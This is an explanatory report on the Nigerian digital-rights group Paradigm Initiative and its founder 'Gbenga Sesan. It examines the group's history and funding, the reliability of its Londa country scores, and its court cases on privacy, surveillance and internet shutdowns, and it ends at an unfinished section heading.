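# Paradigm Initiative and 'Gbenga Sesan: Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa

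## What is Paradigm Initiative, and who is 'Gbenga Sesan?

Paradigm Initiative (PIN) is a non-profit headquartered in Lagos, Nigeria, that works on digital rights and digital inclusion across Africa. Digital rights are human rights such as free expression, privacy and access to information, as they apply online and to digital systems. Digital inclusion is people's practical ability to get online and use digital services, whatever their income, location, sex or disability. 'Gbenga Sesan, a Nigerian engineer, founded PIN and leads it as executive director. PIN matters to AI governance in Africa mainly because it follows law and policy in more than two dozen countries, many of them with few rules on AI, and takes its findings to judges, legislators, the United Nations and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that monitors the continent's human rights treaty.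 AI is a fairly new priority for PIN, which has spent most of its history on older problems, beginning with access to computers.

### From Ajegunle to six countries

Sesan (2025), in *The Paradigm Initiative Story*, traces the idea to 1991, when a teacher turned him away from his school's two computers and told him they were not for people like him. He first used the name Paradigm Initiative Nigeria (PIN) in 2001, for a group of friends who volunteered on technology projects. In February 2007 he resigned from his job, planning to spend $4,000 in savings on computer training for young people. He chose to start in Ajegunle, a poor and crowded district of Lagos. Four volunteers from South Korea came that July to teach the first students, and Sesan's rented flat served as the office. PIN completed its registration as a non-profit in December 2008.

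The organisation's rights work developed alongside its training. In *Echoes from Ajegunle* (2014), Paradigm Initiative Nigeria (PIN) still described itself as a social enterprise that connected under-served young Nigerians with technology, but its projects already included one on internet safety, security and privacy. PIN also led the first drafting of a Digital Rights and Freedom Bill. Both chambers of Nigeria's parliament had passed the bill by 2019, but the president declined to sign it.

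PIN's expansion beyond Nigeria grew out of Sesan's failed attempt to step down as executive director in 2017. A $500,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation had already taken PIN from Lagos into the south-east and north-west of the country. It now has offices in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe, though Paradigm Initiative's *2025 Annual Impact Report* lists only 22 team members across all six countries. When PIN wrote its *Strategic Management Plan (2024-2028)* (2024), it was legally registered only in Nigeria and was seeking recognition in Kenya, Senegal and Zambia.

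The Ajegunle course continues as LIFE, which stands for Life Skills, ICTs, Financial Readiness and Entrepreneurship. Partner organisations teach young people from under-served communities digital and business skills, with some instruction on their rights and safety online, and try to connect them to internships or paid work. Paradigm Initiative counted 707 trainees in 11 countries in its *Impact Report 2024*, up from six countries the year before, and 721 trainees in 12 countries in 2025. That is about 60 people per country per year, so LIFE is closer to a set of small local courses than a mass programme.

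### Sesan's career and appointments

Sesan, born in 1977, studied electronic and electrical engineering at Obafemi Awolowo University in south-western Nigeria. As a student he built websites and trained others to do the same for a fee. In 2002 he joined Junior Achievement of Nigeria, a youth education charity, and from January 2003 he led its Lagos Digital Village, a free computer training centre that Microsoft funded and the Lagos State Government supported. He left because people had to come to the centre to benefit from it, and he thought the places that needed it most were elsewhere. During those years he also took part in the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which shaped much of the later debate about internet governance.

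Sesan, whose organisation now sues government agencies, has also worked with the Nigerian state. He sat on presidential committees on merging the regulation of telecoms, broadcasting and information technology (2006) and on universal broadband (2013), according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. 'Gbenga Sesan*.

His best-known international post has been on the Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, which brings together governments, companies and civil society but takes no binding decisions. Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative's Sesan Gets UN Appointment* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose him in 2022 as one of ten appointed members of the first panel, alongside the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the journalist Maria Ressa. He was still a member in 2024, when the panel met Guterres. In *'Gbenga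 Sesan*, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body that assesses evidence on threats to the world's information, listed him in 2024 as a member of its panel on global standards for AI auditing. Either post may have ended since then.

Sesan clearly still holds two positions. He is PIN's executive director, and he chairs a committee on digitally delivered services at the Standards Organisation of Nigeria, the government's standards body. Techeconomy's *'Gbenga Sesan Gets New Appointment* (2025) dates the news of his election as chair to September 2025. Media Rights Agenda's *Paradigm Initiative Executive Director Elected to Steer National Standards Committee* gives the term as three years, with the option of three more.

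PIN has depended heavily on its founder. Sesan is secretary of the board that oversees him. Its chairman, the economist Pat Utomi, interviewed him for a fellowship in 2008 and has been a trustee since PIN registered. Sesan writes that the board reviews and approves pay, including his own. PIN made leadership succession a priority in its current plan, which seems sensible given how the 2017 attempt went.

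### How PIN works

PIN's main research publication is Londa, an annual set of country reports. Since the 2024 edition, it has included a score for each country. PIN also trains judges, prosecutors and police officers. In 2025 it taught 282 of them in Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia about privacy, digital evidence and related subjects. It supports court cases over privacy and free expression, and runs Ripoti, an online platform where people can report violations of their digital rights.

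Much of PIN's advocacy consists of letters, statements and formal submissions. For example, it addressed the African Commission twice in 2024, on internet shutdowns and the arrest of journalists, and contributed to the Commission's draft study on AI in 2025. With 22 people, PIN has little influence on its own with most governments, which is presumably why it puts effort into coalitions. It is the secretariat for the Net Rights Coalition, which had 410 members in 30 countries in 2025 and issues joint statements when a government blocks a service or proposes a restrictive law. It is also the secretariat for the Global South Alliance, a smaller group with members in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

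PIN's annual conference is the Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum (DRIF). It started in Nigeria in 2013 as the Internet Freedom Forum, with 53 people from one country, and took its present name in 2019. According to Paradigm Initiative's *DRIF25 Report* (2025), in-person attendance was 348 in Nairobi in 2023, 560 in Accra in 2024 and 623 in Lusaka in 2025. PIN launched the latest Londa at the 2026 forum in Abidjan (Global Voices, *The signal we cannot ignore*, 2026).

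DRIF is more a meeting of people who work on digital rights than a negotiation with governments. Of the 1,399 people who registered for Lusaka, 583 came from civil society and 52 from government. Participants in Accra the year before had urged PIN to invite more ministers and regulators. Zambia's technology minister did speak in Lusaka and announced that his government was revising its data protection framework, but the announcement does not show that DRIF prompted the revision.

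### Plans, money and output

For 2024 to 2028, PIN aims to shape 75 digital policies, win five major court cases, train 2.3 million people and raise $35 million. The training target looks out of reach by present methods, since PIN says it directly reached 3,829 participants in 2025 through everything from LIFE courses to webinars. It presumably hopes to close the gap with a new online platform with eight self-paced courses, which it planned to launch at the Abidjan forum.

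The fundraising target works out at $7 million a year. PIN's 2025 report has a financial chapter but gives no total for income or spending, and it identifies funders only by their logos. PIN says it publishes its audited accounts, which are the place to look for an annual budget. The Mott Foundation, a US philanthropy, gave PIN $200,000 for the two years to June 2025, then renewed its support at $250,000 for the next two. The Ford Foundation paid $50,000 towards DRIF in 2024. PIN would need 56 grants the size of Mott's current one running at once to average $7 million a year.

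Sesan's list of supporters over the years includes the Open Society Foundations, Luminate, the Dutch government and the US State Department's human rights bureau, as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft. PIN comments on the conduct of large technology companies and argues for rules that would apply to them, so its readers should know about the funding, even if they have no reason to think it changed a conclusion.

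In the 2025 impact report, Sesan writes of "shrinking funding" and warns that the "funding crunch" will not vanish as suddenly as it arrived. He does not give a cause or an amount. The United States cut most of its foreign aid in 2025, and PIN had received American government money, so a connection is likely, but how much PIN lost is unclear. The visible signs of strain are mild. PIN hired one person that year and ran 17 LIFE cohorts, down from 25 in 2024, though it trained slightly more people in them. It also has some income from an endowment, a long-term investment fund. In its *Strategic Management Plan (2019-2023)* (2021), PIN hoped to build the endowment up to $10 million by the end of 2027.

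PIN publishes many figures about its output, and they need careful reading. Business Hallmark's *Paradigm Initiative Highlights Digital Rights, Inclusion Efforts in 2025 Impact Report* gives 1,830 beneficiaries of PIN's inclusion work in 2025, while PIN's own text gives "over 1,900". Not all of them were trainees in the ordinary sense, since 638 were university students who took part through a campus tour built around a board game on digital rights. For the second quarter of 2026, Business Hallmark's *Paradigm Initiative Engages Over 1,300 Stakeholders in Digital Rights Drive Across Africa* (2026) reports more than 1,300 "stakeholders" in 11 countries. That quarter included the Abidjan forum, so conference delegates may account for much of the total.

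PIN's claimed media reach of 3.07 billion in 2025, about twice the population of Africa, is its least informative figure. A total that large can only come from adding up the potential audiences of every outlet that carried a story, which counts the same people many times. PIN's website had 20,000 visitors that year. PIN also exceeded the five-year plan's target of 1.8 billion in the first year alone, which suggests that the measure is too loose to guide planning.

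Cumulative totals have the same problem. Techeconomy's *PIN Celebrates 15 Years of Impact* (2022) gave a headline total of 5,000 under-served young people for PIN's fifteenth anniversary, while the plan PIN published in 2024 gives 150,350. Given how many people LIFE trains in a year, the larger figure must include many who had much less contact with PIN than a course provides. All these numbers show that PIN is busy in many places, but not whether anyone found work or any official behaved differently.

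### The African Commission and the Declaration

PIN judges governments against an outside standard, the Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa. How seriously a government should take a bad Londa score depends partly on whether the Declaration binds it. The Declaration does not bind states by itself, but part of it explains in detail what a binding treaty requires.

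The treaty is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which has been in force since 1986 and has been ratified by every member of the African Union except Morocco. It set up the African Commission, which hears complaints against states and examines the reports they must submit every two years. Article 45 also tasks the Commission with formulating principles and rules on which governments can base their laws. The Commission has no power to enforce. Its decisions on complaints are recommendations, and states often ignore them. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can issue binding judgments, but only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

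The Commission adopted the Declaration in 2019 under Article 45, replacing a shorter one from 2002. It is soft law, which no state signed or ratified, but it is worded as a set of obligations. States "shall" not cut the public off from the internet. They must put targeted surveillance under the prior control of an independent judicial authority and pass laws to protect personal data. One provision requires states to ensure that internet companies' use of AI is compatible with human rights. Under the last principle, governments should put the Declaration into effect and describe their progress in their reports under the Charter.

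The Declaration's legal force varies with the subject. Article 9 of the Charter protects the right to receive information and to express opinions, and the Declaration is the Commission's interpretation of that article. A government that shuts down the internet before an election may therefore be breaking the Charter itself, with the Declaration as strong evidence of what the Charter requires. The Declaration has less force on privacy, because the Charter has no article on it. Binding privacy duties come chiefly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most African states have ratified, and the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which binds only the minority that have joined it. A government that gets a poor mark on surveillance safeguards could fairly reply that it never agreed to those particular safeguards, but it would have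 a harder time defending a shutdown that way.

A regional court can go further. Media Rights Agenda's *ECOWAS Court Declares Internet Access a Right* (2026) describes a ruling by the court of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, that the right to free expression includes internet access. The court ordered Nigeria's federal government to pay a journalist 10 million naira, and the judgment is legally binding on Nigeria.

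The Commission relies on reporting and persuasion instead, and PIN has found a role in this work. One commissioner serves as Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression and reports to the full Commission on how states are doing. PIN presents Londa as a shadow report to hers, an outside account to read alongside the official one. The Commission's soft law is also still growing. The Commission reviewed draft guidelines on information integrity in July 2026 and has since opened them to public comment, according to CIPESA's *Information Integrity as Africa Shapes Digital Platforms Governance*. If it adopts them, they too will guide states without binding them.

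## How does the Londa report score countries, and what can the score show?

Londa, named after a Zulu word meaning to protect or defend, grew out of annual reports on digital rights that PIN began in 2016. For years the findings came only as text. The report covered 22 countries in its 2021 edition (Development Diaries, *Paradigm Initiative Makes Digital Rights Calls*) and 26 in its 2023 edition (Amumpaire, *2024 Digital Rights and Inclusion in Africa Report*). PIN covered 27 countries in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

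The Score Index first appeared in the 2024 edition, which PIN launched in Lusaka in April 2025. Only two years of scores exist so far, too few to show a trend.

### Who writes the country reports

Researchers who specialise in digital rights write the country reports, and Paradigm Initiative (PIN) edits them. PIN's *Londa 2025 Digital Rights and Inclusion in Africa Report* (2026) names the authors for 24 of its 29 countries. The authors for Angola, Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania and Tunisia are anonymous, presumably for their safety. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means readers cannot check who scored those countries.

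Some of the authors work for PIN. Khadijah El-Usman, who co-wrote the Nigeria report, is a senior programme officer there, according to Tech Economy's *Nigerians Online Data at Risk, Paradigm Initiative Cautions*. The people who wrote the Senegal and Zimbabwe reports also sit on the editorial team, and Sesan is chief editor. PIN's staff therefore help score governments that PIN lobbies or takes to court. That is a reason to read the evidence behind the scores, though it doesn't make them wrong.

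Methods vary from country to country. The Kenya report draws on a review of laws and policies, news coverage, and interviews with regulators and people in the industry. The Rwanda report draws on interviews with civil society members and community leaders. The Sierra Leone report relies on published material such as official websites, articles and press releases. In Lesotho, some private organisations refused to let their staff talk to the researcher. These differences matter little for the text of the reports, which cites its sources, but they matter more when people compare the 29 countries' scores.

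### Twelve indicators and sixty points

Researchers mark each country on 12 indicators. Six of them mainly concern how the state treats people's speech, communications and access:

- internet shutdowns
- laws against false news
- sedition laws
- arbitrary arrests and harassment of journalists, activists and citizens
- demands that internet companies remove content without due process
- interception of private communications

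The other six mainly concern laws, plans and public services:

- policies for universal and affordable internet access
- data protection law
- publication of information about digital technologies without waiting for a request
- national strategies on AI and other emerging technologies
- measures for children's safety and privacy online
- digital inclusion

This grouping helps show where a country's points come from, but it is not PIN's, and its categories can overlap. For example, a sedition law is also a legal framework, and a mark for data protection may reflect how well a regulator does its job.

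Each indicator corresponds to a principle in the Declaration and is marked 1 (not compliant), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (considerably) or 5 (fully compliant). PIN adds the 12 marks without weighting them, so a point for an AI strategy counts as much as a point for not arresting journalists. The indicators for internet access and digital inclusion also overlap. For example, Kenya's researcher cites the same public fund for connecting poorly served areas under both.

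The lowest possible total is 12, so Sudan's score of 20 is only eight points above the minimum. The midpoint of the scale is 36.

Researchers must justify every mark in a sentence or two, and PIN prints the justifications beside the scores. This is the best feature of the index, because it lets outsiders see when a justification doesn't support its mark.

### The 2025 scores

South Africa came first in 2025 with 47, followed by Ghana with 43 and Namibia with 42. No country came close to 60. The table gives scores for ten countries in both years, drawn from the report itself, Global Voices and the Kenyan press.

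| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 42 | 43 | +1 |
| Senegal | 34 | 38 | +4 |
| Egypt | 32 | 38 | +6 |
| Kenya | 34 | 37 | +3 |
| Rwanda | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Botswana | 28 | 35 | +7 |
| Nigeria | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Togo | 29 | 28 | −1 |
| Mozambique | 23 | 24 | +1 |
| Sudan | 21 | 20 | −1 |

PIN's verbal labels are broad. Ghana with 43 and Nigeria with 35 both count as moderately compliant.

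Newspapers mostly report ranks, which are less reliable than the scores. Okonji (2026), in *Nigeria Drops in Africa’s Digital Rights Score Index as South Africa Leads*, reports that Nigeria fell five places, but Nigeria lost only one point. Kenya rose from tenth to seventh according to Tech-ish's *Kenya’s Digital Rights Score Went Up in 2025*, and from ninth to sixth according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya climbs to sixth place in Africa’s digital rights ranking*. Ties probably explain the difference. Senegal and Egypt share 38 points in 2025, and a newspaper can count them as two places or one. Similarly, the 2024 list placed Senegal three places above Kenya, though both had 34 points.

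The top ten looks doubtful. Botswana is missing from the list, though it has the same score as Nigeria, which placed tenth. Lesotho is missing too, though its country report gives it a score of 36, which should have put it ahead of Nigeria, so either that score or the ranking is wrong.

### What the total hides: Nigeria and Rwanda

Nigeria and Rwanda finished one point apart in 2025, with quite different records.

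| Indicator | Nigeria 2024 | Nigeria 2025 | Rwanda 2024 | Rwanda 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdowns | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| False-news laws | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sedition laws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arrests and harassment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Content removal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Interception | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **State conduct (of 30)** | **15** | **13** | **14** | **16** |
| Internet access policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
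| Data protection | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Publishing information | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI strategy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Child safety | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital inclusion | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Frameworks (of 30)** | **21** | **22** | **22** | **20** |
| **Total (of 60)** | **36** | **35** | **36** | **36** |

Both governments did much better on frameworks than on conduct, and both got the lowest possible mark for arrests. A total score of 35 or 36 shows neither fact. Nigeria's total fell by one point because it lost two points on conduct and gained one on frameworks, where a court judgment in favour of its freedom of information law raised one mark.

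Rwanda's lead over Nigeria on conduct comes largely from internet shutdowns. Rwanda has never had one, according to the report's researcher for the country, and gets 5 points where Nigeria gets 3. Without the shutdown score, Rwanda has 11 points out of 25 and Nigeria has 10. A government that taps phones without warrants can therefore still get a middling conduct score if it keeps the internet on.

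Rwanda's unchanged total is even less informative, because its conduct marks rose by two points in 2025 while its framework marks fell by two. It is hard to see what improved. The mark for sedition rose from 2 to 3, although the country report describes the renewed arrest of the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire and the detention of journalists, and says that prosecutors have often used sedition provisions against political dissidents.

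### Do researchers apply the same standard?

That sedition mark also raises a question about consistency between countries. Nigeria gets a 1 for sedition, and the only printed justification is that the legislation exists. Rwanda gets a 3 despite the prosecutions. On interception, Nigeria gets the more lenient score. Its researchers report a proven practice of surveillance and give a 3, while Rwanda's researcher reports many proven cases of illegal or warrantless phone tapping and gives a 1.

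If both countries had the same mark for sedition, Nigeria would finish one point ahead of Rwanda. If they had the same mark for interception instead, Rwanda's lead would grow to three points. Their order therefore depends on judgments that two sets of researchers seem to have made by different standards.

The false-news marks are also difficult to follow. The researcher for Rwanda gives the country a 3, saying that the state has not adopted or used a specific false-news law against its critics. But the same country report describes a journalist in detention on charges that include publishing false information.

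PIN's method section names the editorial team but describes no second scorer and no rule for what separates a 2 from a 3 on a given indicator. The editors may well compare marks informally, but if they do, the printed tables suggest they don't catch everything. A difference of one mark on three indicators produces a three-point gap, so small differences between countries probably mean very little. The 27-point gap between South Africa and Sudan is too large for any plausible disagreement between researchers to close.

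The report also contradicts itself on shutdowns in Nigeria. The Nigerian researchers found no government-ordered shutdown in 2025. They mention a disruption in Zamfara, a north-western state, but could not verify that the authorities had ordered it. PIN's continental overview in the same report lists Nigeria among the countries with shutdowns, citing northern Zamfara from August to October and the town of Birnin Gwari since 2021. The international digital rights group Access Now also counts Nigeria among 15 African countries with shutdowns in 2025 in its *KeepItOn 2025 Internet Shutdowns Report*.

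The researchers were right to be careful about whether the Nigerian government cut the connection, because the facts are disputed. But their mark of 3 doesn't fit their finding. If there was no shutdown, Nigeria should have scored about as well as Rwanda. If the authorities did keep parts of Zamfara offline for months, "moderately compliant" seems too high a rating.

### Higher scores in bad years

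Kenya is the clearest case of a country whose score rose while respect for rights worsened. Police arrested Albert Ojwang, a blogger, on 7 June 2025 after the deputy head of the force accused him of defamation, and he died in custody the next day. The police first said he had injured himself, but an autopsy contradicted them, and officers now face murder charges, as Tech-ish reports. During protests on 25 June, access to Telegram dropped sharply on several networks, and the communications regulator ordered broadcasters to stop live coverage. *World Report 2026; Kenya* (2026) also includes reports that plain-clothes security forces abducted and tortured people they suspected of organising protests.

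Kenya gained two points for publishing a national AI strategy and two more for child safety, where the regulator had issued guidelines to the industry. Those four points exceed the three-point rise the press reported. Tech-ish concludes that the index partly measures whether a legal framework exists, and that a country can write rules without following them.

That is true of AI and child safety, but it doesn't explain everything. Kenya's mark for arrests also rose, from 1 to 2, even though there were numerous arbitrary arrests, according to the justification for the mark. Its mark for interception rose from 1 to 2 in the year that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found spyware on a documentary maker's phone. Kenya kept a 5 for data protection despite a breach of the state's company registry that exposed information on millions of businesses. Only the mark for content removal fell,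 from 4 to 2, after a new law gave the state more power to take down posts. The rise in the sedition mark was better justified, since Kenyan judges had resisted the government's attempts to punish critics.

Kenya's total is uncertain. The press gives 37, but the French edition of Londa has 35, and the 2025 marks in its table appear to add up to 38. The 2024 marks appear to add up to 30, but the printed total is 34. Kenya gained one, three or eight points, depending on which figures are right. The French edition shows other signs of hasty production (in one table, Togo appears as "Aller", French for "to go"), so the error may be in the typesetting rather than the scoring.

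Mozambique gained a point in the year its government issued a decree allowing it to suspend telecommunications when it sees a threat to public security. PIN's overview criticises the decree as open to abuse. Egypt, which had published a second AI strategy and an open data policy, gained six points, though its laws still allowed indefinite surveillance.

Zambia shows that a good score doesn't reliably predict how a government will act. It came third in the 2024 edition, according to ITEdgeNews' *Paradigm Initiative Launches New Digital Rights Score Index at DRIF 2025*. In 2025 it came sixth, between Egypt and Kenya, so it must have scored 37 or 38. Early in 2026, its government forced RightsCon, the largest international conference on digital rights, to postpone less than a week before the opening. Global Voices calls this a cancellation in practice and reports that advocates are wondering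 how far Zambia's next score will fall.

The 2025 edition could not include an event in 2026, and the event may not affect scores much in the next edition either. None of the 12 indicators covers freedom of assembly. The closest covers arrests and harassment, and a country can lose at most four points on any one indicator. Zambia could lose the most points possible on that indicator and still score about as well as Botswana did before its recent reforms, or better.

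### How other indexes rate the same countries

The American non-profit Freedom House also scores countries, out of 100, in its annual *Freedom on the Net* report. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) was much harsher on Kenya than Londa was, reporting a six-point drop, the most severe of 72 countries. The main cause was the government's response to protests in June 2024, when it cut connectivity for about seven hours and arrested hundreds of people. Those events happened in the period covered by Londa's 2024 edition, so the drop doesn't directly contradict the rise that PIN recorded for 2025.

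Both indexes show a decline in Nigeria, but they differ on its size. Freedom House (2026) lists Nigeria among the year's significant declines because of the disruptions in Zamfara. PIN left Nigeria's shutdown mark unchanged and lowered its overall score by one point for other reasons.

Londa's scores differ most from Freedom House's on Egypt. Freedom House's 2023 scores were 73 for South Africa, 66 for Kenya and 28 for Egypt, while Londa scores Egypt one point above Kenya. The two years of new strategies between the scores would hardly explain this reversal.

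The CIVICUS Monitor, which rates how free people are to organise, protest and speak, covers more of the same countries.

| Country | Londa 2025 (of 60) | CIVICUS Monitor (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 47 | 60 |
| Ghana | 43 | 60 |
| Egypt | 38 | 18 |
| Kenya | 37 | 31 |
| Rwanda | 36 | 25 |
| Botswana | 35 | 72 |
| Sudan | 20 | 9 |

South Africa and Ghana are near the top in both sources, and Sudan is at the bottom. The rankings in between differ sharply. Botswana does best of these seven on civic freedom but comes second to last in Londa, while Egypt, which CIVICUS classes as closed, comes third in Londa.

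Some disagreement is reasonable because the indexes measure different things. CIVICUS gives no credit for rural broadband or a data protection law, though people benefit from both. But Londa's total is a poor guide to whether it is safer to criticise the government online in Egypt or Botswana. Its marks for arrests, sedition and interception would be more useful for that comparison.

Londa's advantage is its coverage of 29 countries. Freedom House assessed 17 African countries in 2023, and for its 2026 edition it paused work on 34 countries, leaving 38 worldwide. For several of the countries it covers, Londa may soon be the only regular assessment of digital rights that uses a common format.

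### The case for having a score

PIN wants the index mainly as a tool for advocates. *Scoring Rights Globally and Driving Impact* (2025), an Internet Governance Forum workshop description, argues that a regional ranking can reflect African practices and experience because it measures states against an African standard. The argument has some force, since a minister can dismiss an American organisation's score as foreign more easily than one that cites the African Commission. The programme of the African IGF (2025), the regional counterpart of the UN forum, describes Londa as a way for advocates to record violations and developments. That record would be useful even without scores.

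PIN also uses Londa as its shadow report to the African Commission, whose Special Rapporteur, Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, contributed reflections to the 2025 edition. She criticised governments for cutting internet access around elections and for threatening and arresting journalists, but she didn't refer to the scores. Her participation shows that PIN has her attention, though it also makes Londa slightly less independent of the Commission.

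Londa's scores reach more people than its 29 country reports. Paradigm Initiative's *Londa 2025* page shows 113 downloads of the full report in English and 54 in French, while newspapers in Nigeria and Kenya ran headlines about the ranking. Most people who hear about Londa will therefore hear only about the scores, which are its least reliable part.

The scores may also give governments the wrong incentive. A ministry that wants a better total can publish a strategy or a set of guidelines, as Kenya did, without restraining the police. Advocates can counter this by pointing to individual scores. Nigeria's researchers give the existence of the sedition law as their only reason for a score of 1. Repealing it could therefore raise that score by up to four points, and parliament could do so without spending anything.

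## What has Paradigm Initiative done about surveillance, shutdowns and personal data?

PIN began its rights work to protect its own trainees. In CIVICUS's *As physical civic space shrinks, many turn to digital platforms*, Sesan recalls that Nigerian police assumed anyone with a laptop was a cybercriminal, so teaching young people to use computers exposed them to arrest. PIN set out to change the law, and has since gone to court, drafted a bill, recorded violations and lobbied the African Commission. Its clearest win is against a pizza chain, and it has had much more difficulty influencing governments.

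### The Domino's case

Chukwunweike Araka used Jumia Food, a delivery app that has since closed, to order from Domino's Pizza in Nigeria. Jumia gave Domino's his details for the order. From December 2023 Domino's also used them to send him advertisements that began "Hi Jumians", and he had received 16 by late May 2024, according to TechEconomy's *Data Privacy* (2025). He complained to Jumia, which told Domino's to stop. BusinessDay's *Chukwunweike Akosa Araka v. Ecart Internet Serviced Nigeria Limited* reports that the messages started again after he ordered through another app, Glovo. PIN received the case through its reporting platform, Ripoti, and supported the lawsuit, which a private law firm argued.

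Eat 'N' Go, which runs Domino's in Nigeria, replied that Araka had consented to the use of his data and could have opted out of the messages. Justice Emeka Nwite of the Federal High Court in Abuja ruled against the company on 18 February 2025. He accepted that fulfilling a food order required Araka's data, but found that nothing in the contract allowed using it for marketing. The law firm Jackson, Etti & Edu explains in *Recent judgment of the Federal High Court in Chukwunweike Akosa Araka* (2025) that the opt-out button was no defence because the messages were illegal to begin with.

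The judge found that Domino's had breached Araka's right to privacy under section 37 of the Constitution. He also found that it had breached sections 25 and 26 of the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, which require a lawful basis for using personal data and set conditions for consent. He ordered Domino's to erase Araka's data, stop the messages and pay him ₦3 million (about $2,000). Araka had asked for ₦120 million. Jumia was not held liable because it had forwarded his complaint.

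PIN slightly overstates the ruling's importance by calling it a landmark. Its main legal point, that the constitutional right to privacy covers personal data, was already established. Izuogu (2025), in *Data Protection Case Review*, cites a 2021 Court of Appeal decision. Izuogu also sees gaps in the reasoning. The judge seems to have treated acceptance of Jumia's terms and conditions as consent, though the Act requires a clear, active agreement. He also didn't consider whether Domino's had a "legitimate interest" in advertising to existing customers, which is another lawful basis under the Act. The next company in this position will probably make that argument.

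Still, the judgment penalizes a very common practice, and others have won similar cases. In June 2026, another judge of the same court ordered the financial group GTCO to stop advertising to a man who was not its customer and to disclose where it got his data, according to Nairametrics' *Court orders GTCO to stop sending messages to non-customer* (2026). *Court Orders GTCO to Cease Unsolicited Marketing to Non-Customers*, a commentary by the law firm OAL, treats the two rulings as part of the same line of precedent.

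### Suing the Nigerian state

PIN had 11 active cases in 2025, and the Domino's case was the only win it reported that year. Its cases against Nigerian government bodies have gone less well.

In 2016 PIN, Media Rights Agenda and the EiE Project, a Nigerian civic group, challenged two sections of the Cybercrimes Act. Section 24 criminalizes certain offensive or false online messages. Section 38 requires telecoms and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications and give them to the authorities on request, so the case was partly about surveillance. PIN lost in the Federal High Court in January 2017 and in the Court of Appeal the next year, even though the attorney general had declared himself neutral and none of the respondents came to the appeal hearing. One appeal judge agreed, however, that the law needed review to make it less arbitrary. The Supreme Court received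 a further appeal in January 2019. A chronology from Paradigm Initiative (2021) ends that September, with the applicants still asking for a hearing date.

The kind of change PIN had argued for did not come from its own lawsuit. The ECOWAS Court ruled in July 2020 that the Act violated freedom of expression, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *West Africa court orders Nigeria to refrain from sanctioning media* (2021). Parliament narrowed section 24 in 2024, and a further bill to protect journalists has passed its first reading, according to allAfrica's *Nigeran Lawmakers Move to Amend Cybercrime Law, Seek Protection for Journalists*.

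PIN has also sued the National Identity Management Commission (NIMC), which runs Nigeria's digital identity database, at least twice. In the first case, it asked the court to suspend the identity scheme until Nigeria had a data protection law. The judge dismissed the suit because another government agency had issued a data protection regulation while the case was pending. According to Nigeria Communications Week's *Court Tasks NIMC on Security and Privacy*, she also told NIMC to do more about security and praised PIN for suing.

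Nigeria passed a full data protection law in 2023. PIN had wanted one for years, and so had the World Bank, which made it a condition of $430 million in funding for the identity scheme (Biometric Update's *Nigeria’s NIMC fights off data breach accusations, flags 5 data harvesting websites*). That condition probably did more to get the law passed than the dismissed lawsuit did.

In the second case, in 2024, PIN found a website, AnyVerify, selling Nigerians' personal data for as little as ₦100 (about seven US cents). It bought the records of senior officials, including the communications minister, as evidence. NIMC denied any breach, said its database was secure and named AnyVerify among five sites it had not authorised. PIN's and NIMC's accounts could both be true, because the purchase shows that someone was selling personal data, but not whether the seller broke into NIMC's database or got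 the records from an organisation with legitimate access. Sesan has himself raised concerns about the outside vendors that handle national data.

PIN sued NIMC, the central bank, the immigration service and the tax authority in October 2024. It wants the court to find that a leak occurred and to hold the agencies responsible. Sesan says in Leadership's *Firm sues NIMC, others on digital rights breach allegations* (2024) that up to 43 million people were affected, though buying a few officials' records can't establish that figure. The court had scheduled a hearing for January 2025.

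### Court cases over blocked services

Nigeria blocked Twitter on 5 June 2021, three days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and threatened to prosecute people who kept using the platform. PIN sued in the ECOWAS Court with four other organisations and four journalists, and the court joined their suit to three others (Media Rights Agenda, 2022). The court first granted relief in a suit by another Nigerian group, the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project, ordering Nigeria in June 2021 not to punish anyone for using Twitter while the case continued.

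In its final judgment on 14 July 2022, the court held that the ban violated the African Charter and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It ordered Nigeria to amend its laws and not to block the platform again. The government had already lifted the ban that January (Access Now, 2022), so the judgment didn't restore anyone's access, but it is valuable as a binding order against another ban. PIN shares the credit with many other applicants.

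PIN has overstated its part in a similar case in Kenya. Paradigm Initiative's *May 2025 Newsletter* (2025) has the headline "PIN sues for Internet protection in Kenya", and TechCabal's *Kenya bars Safaricom, Airtel, regulator from future internet shutdowns* (2025) also lists it as a petitioner. The court papers, published by the lead petitioner, ICJ Kenya (2025), list PIN as an interested party, which is an organisation with a stake in a case that others brought. The petition concerns the internet shutdown during protests on 25 June 2024 and the blocking of Telegram during national exams in 2023 and 2024. The day after the petition was filed, Justice Bahati Mwamuye barred the communications regulator and the phone companies Safaricom and Airtel from shutting down or slowing the internet until the court decides the case (Walter, *Court blocks government, mobile operators from shutting down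 internet*, 2025).

The order did not prevent the Telegram disruption six weeks later, in June 2025. That disruption was smaller than the shutdown a year earlier, and the order may partly explain why.

### A bill in its tenth year

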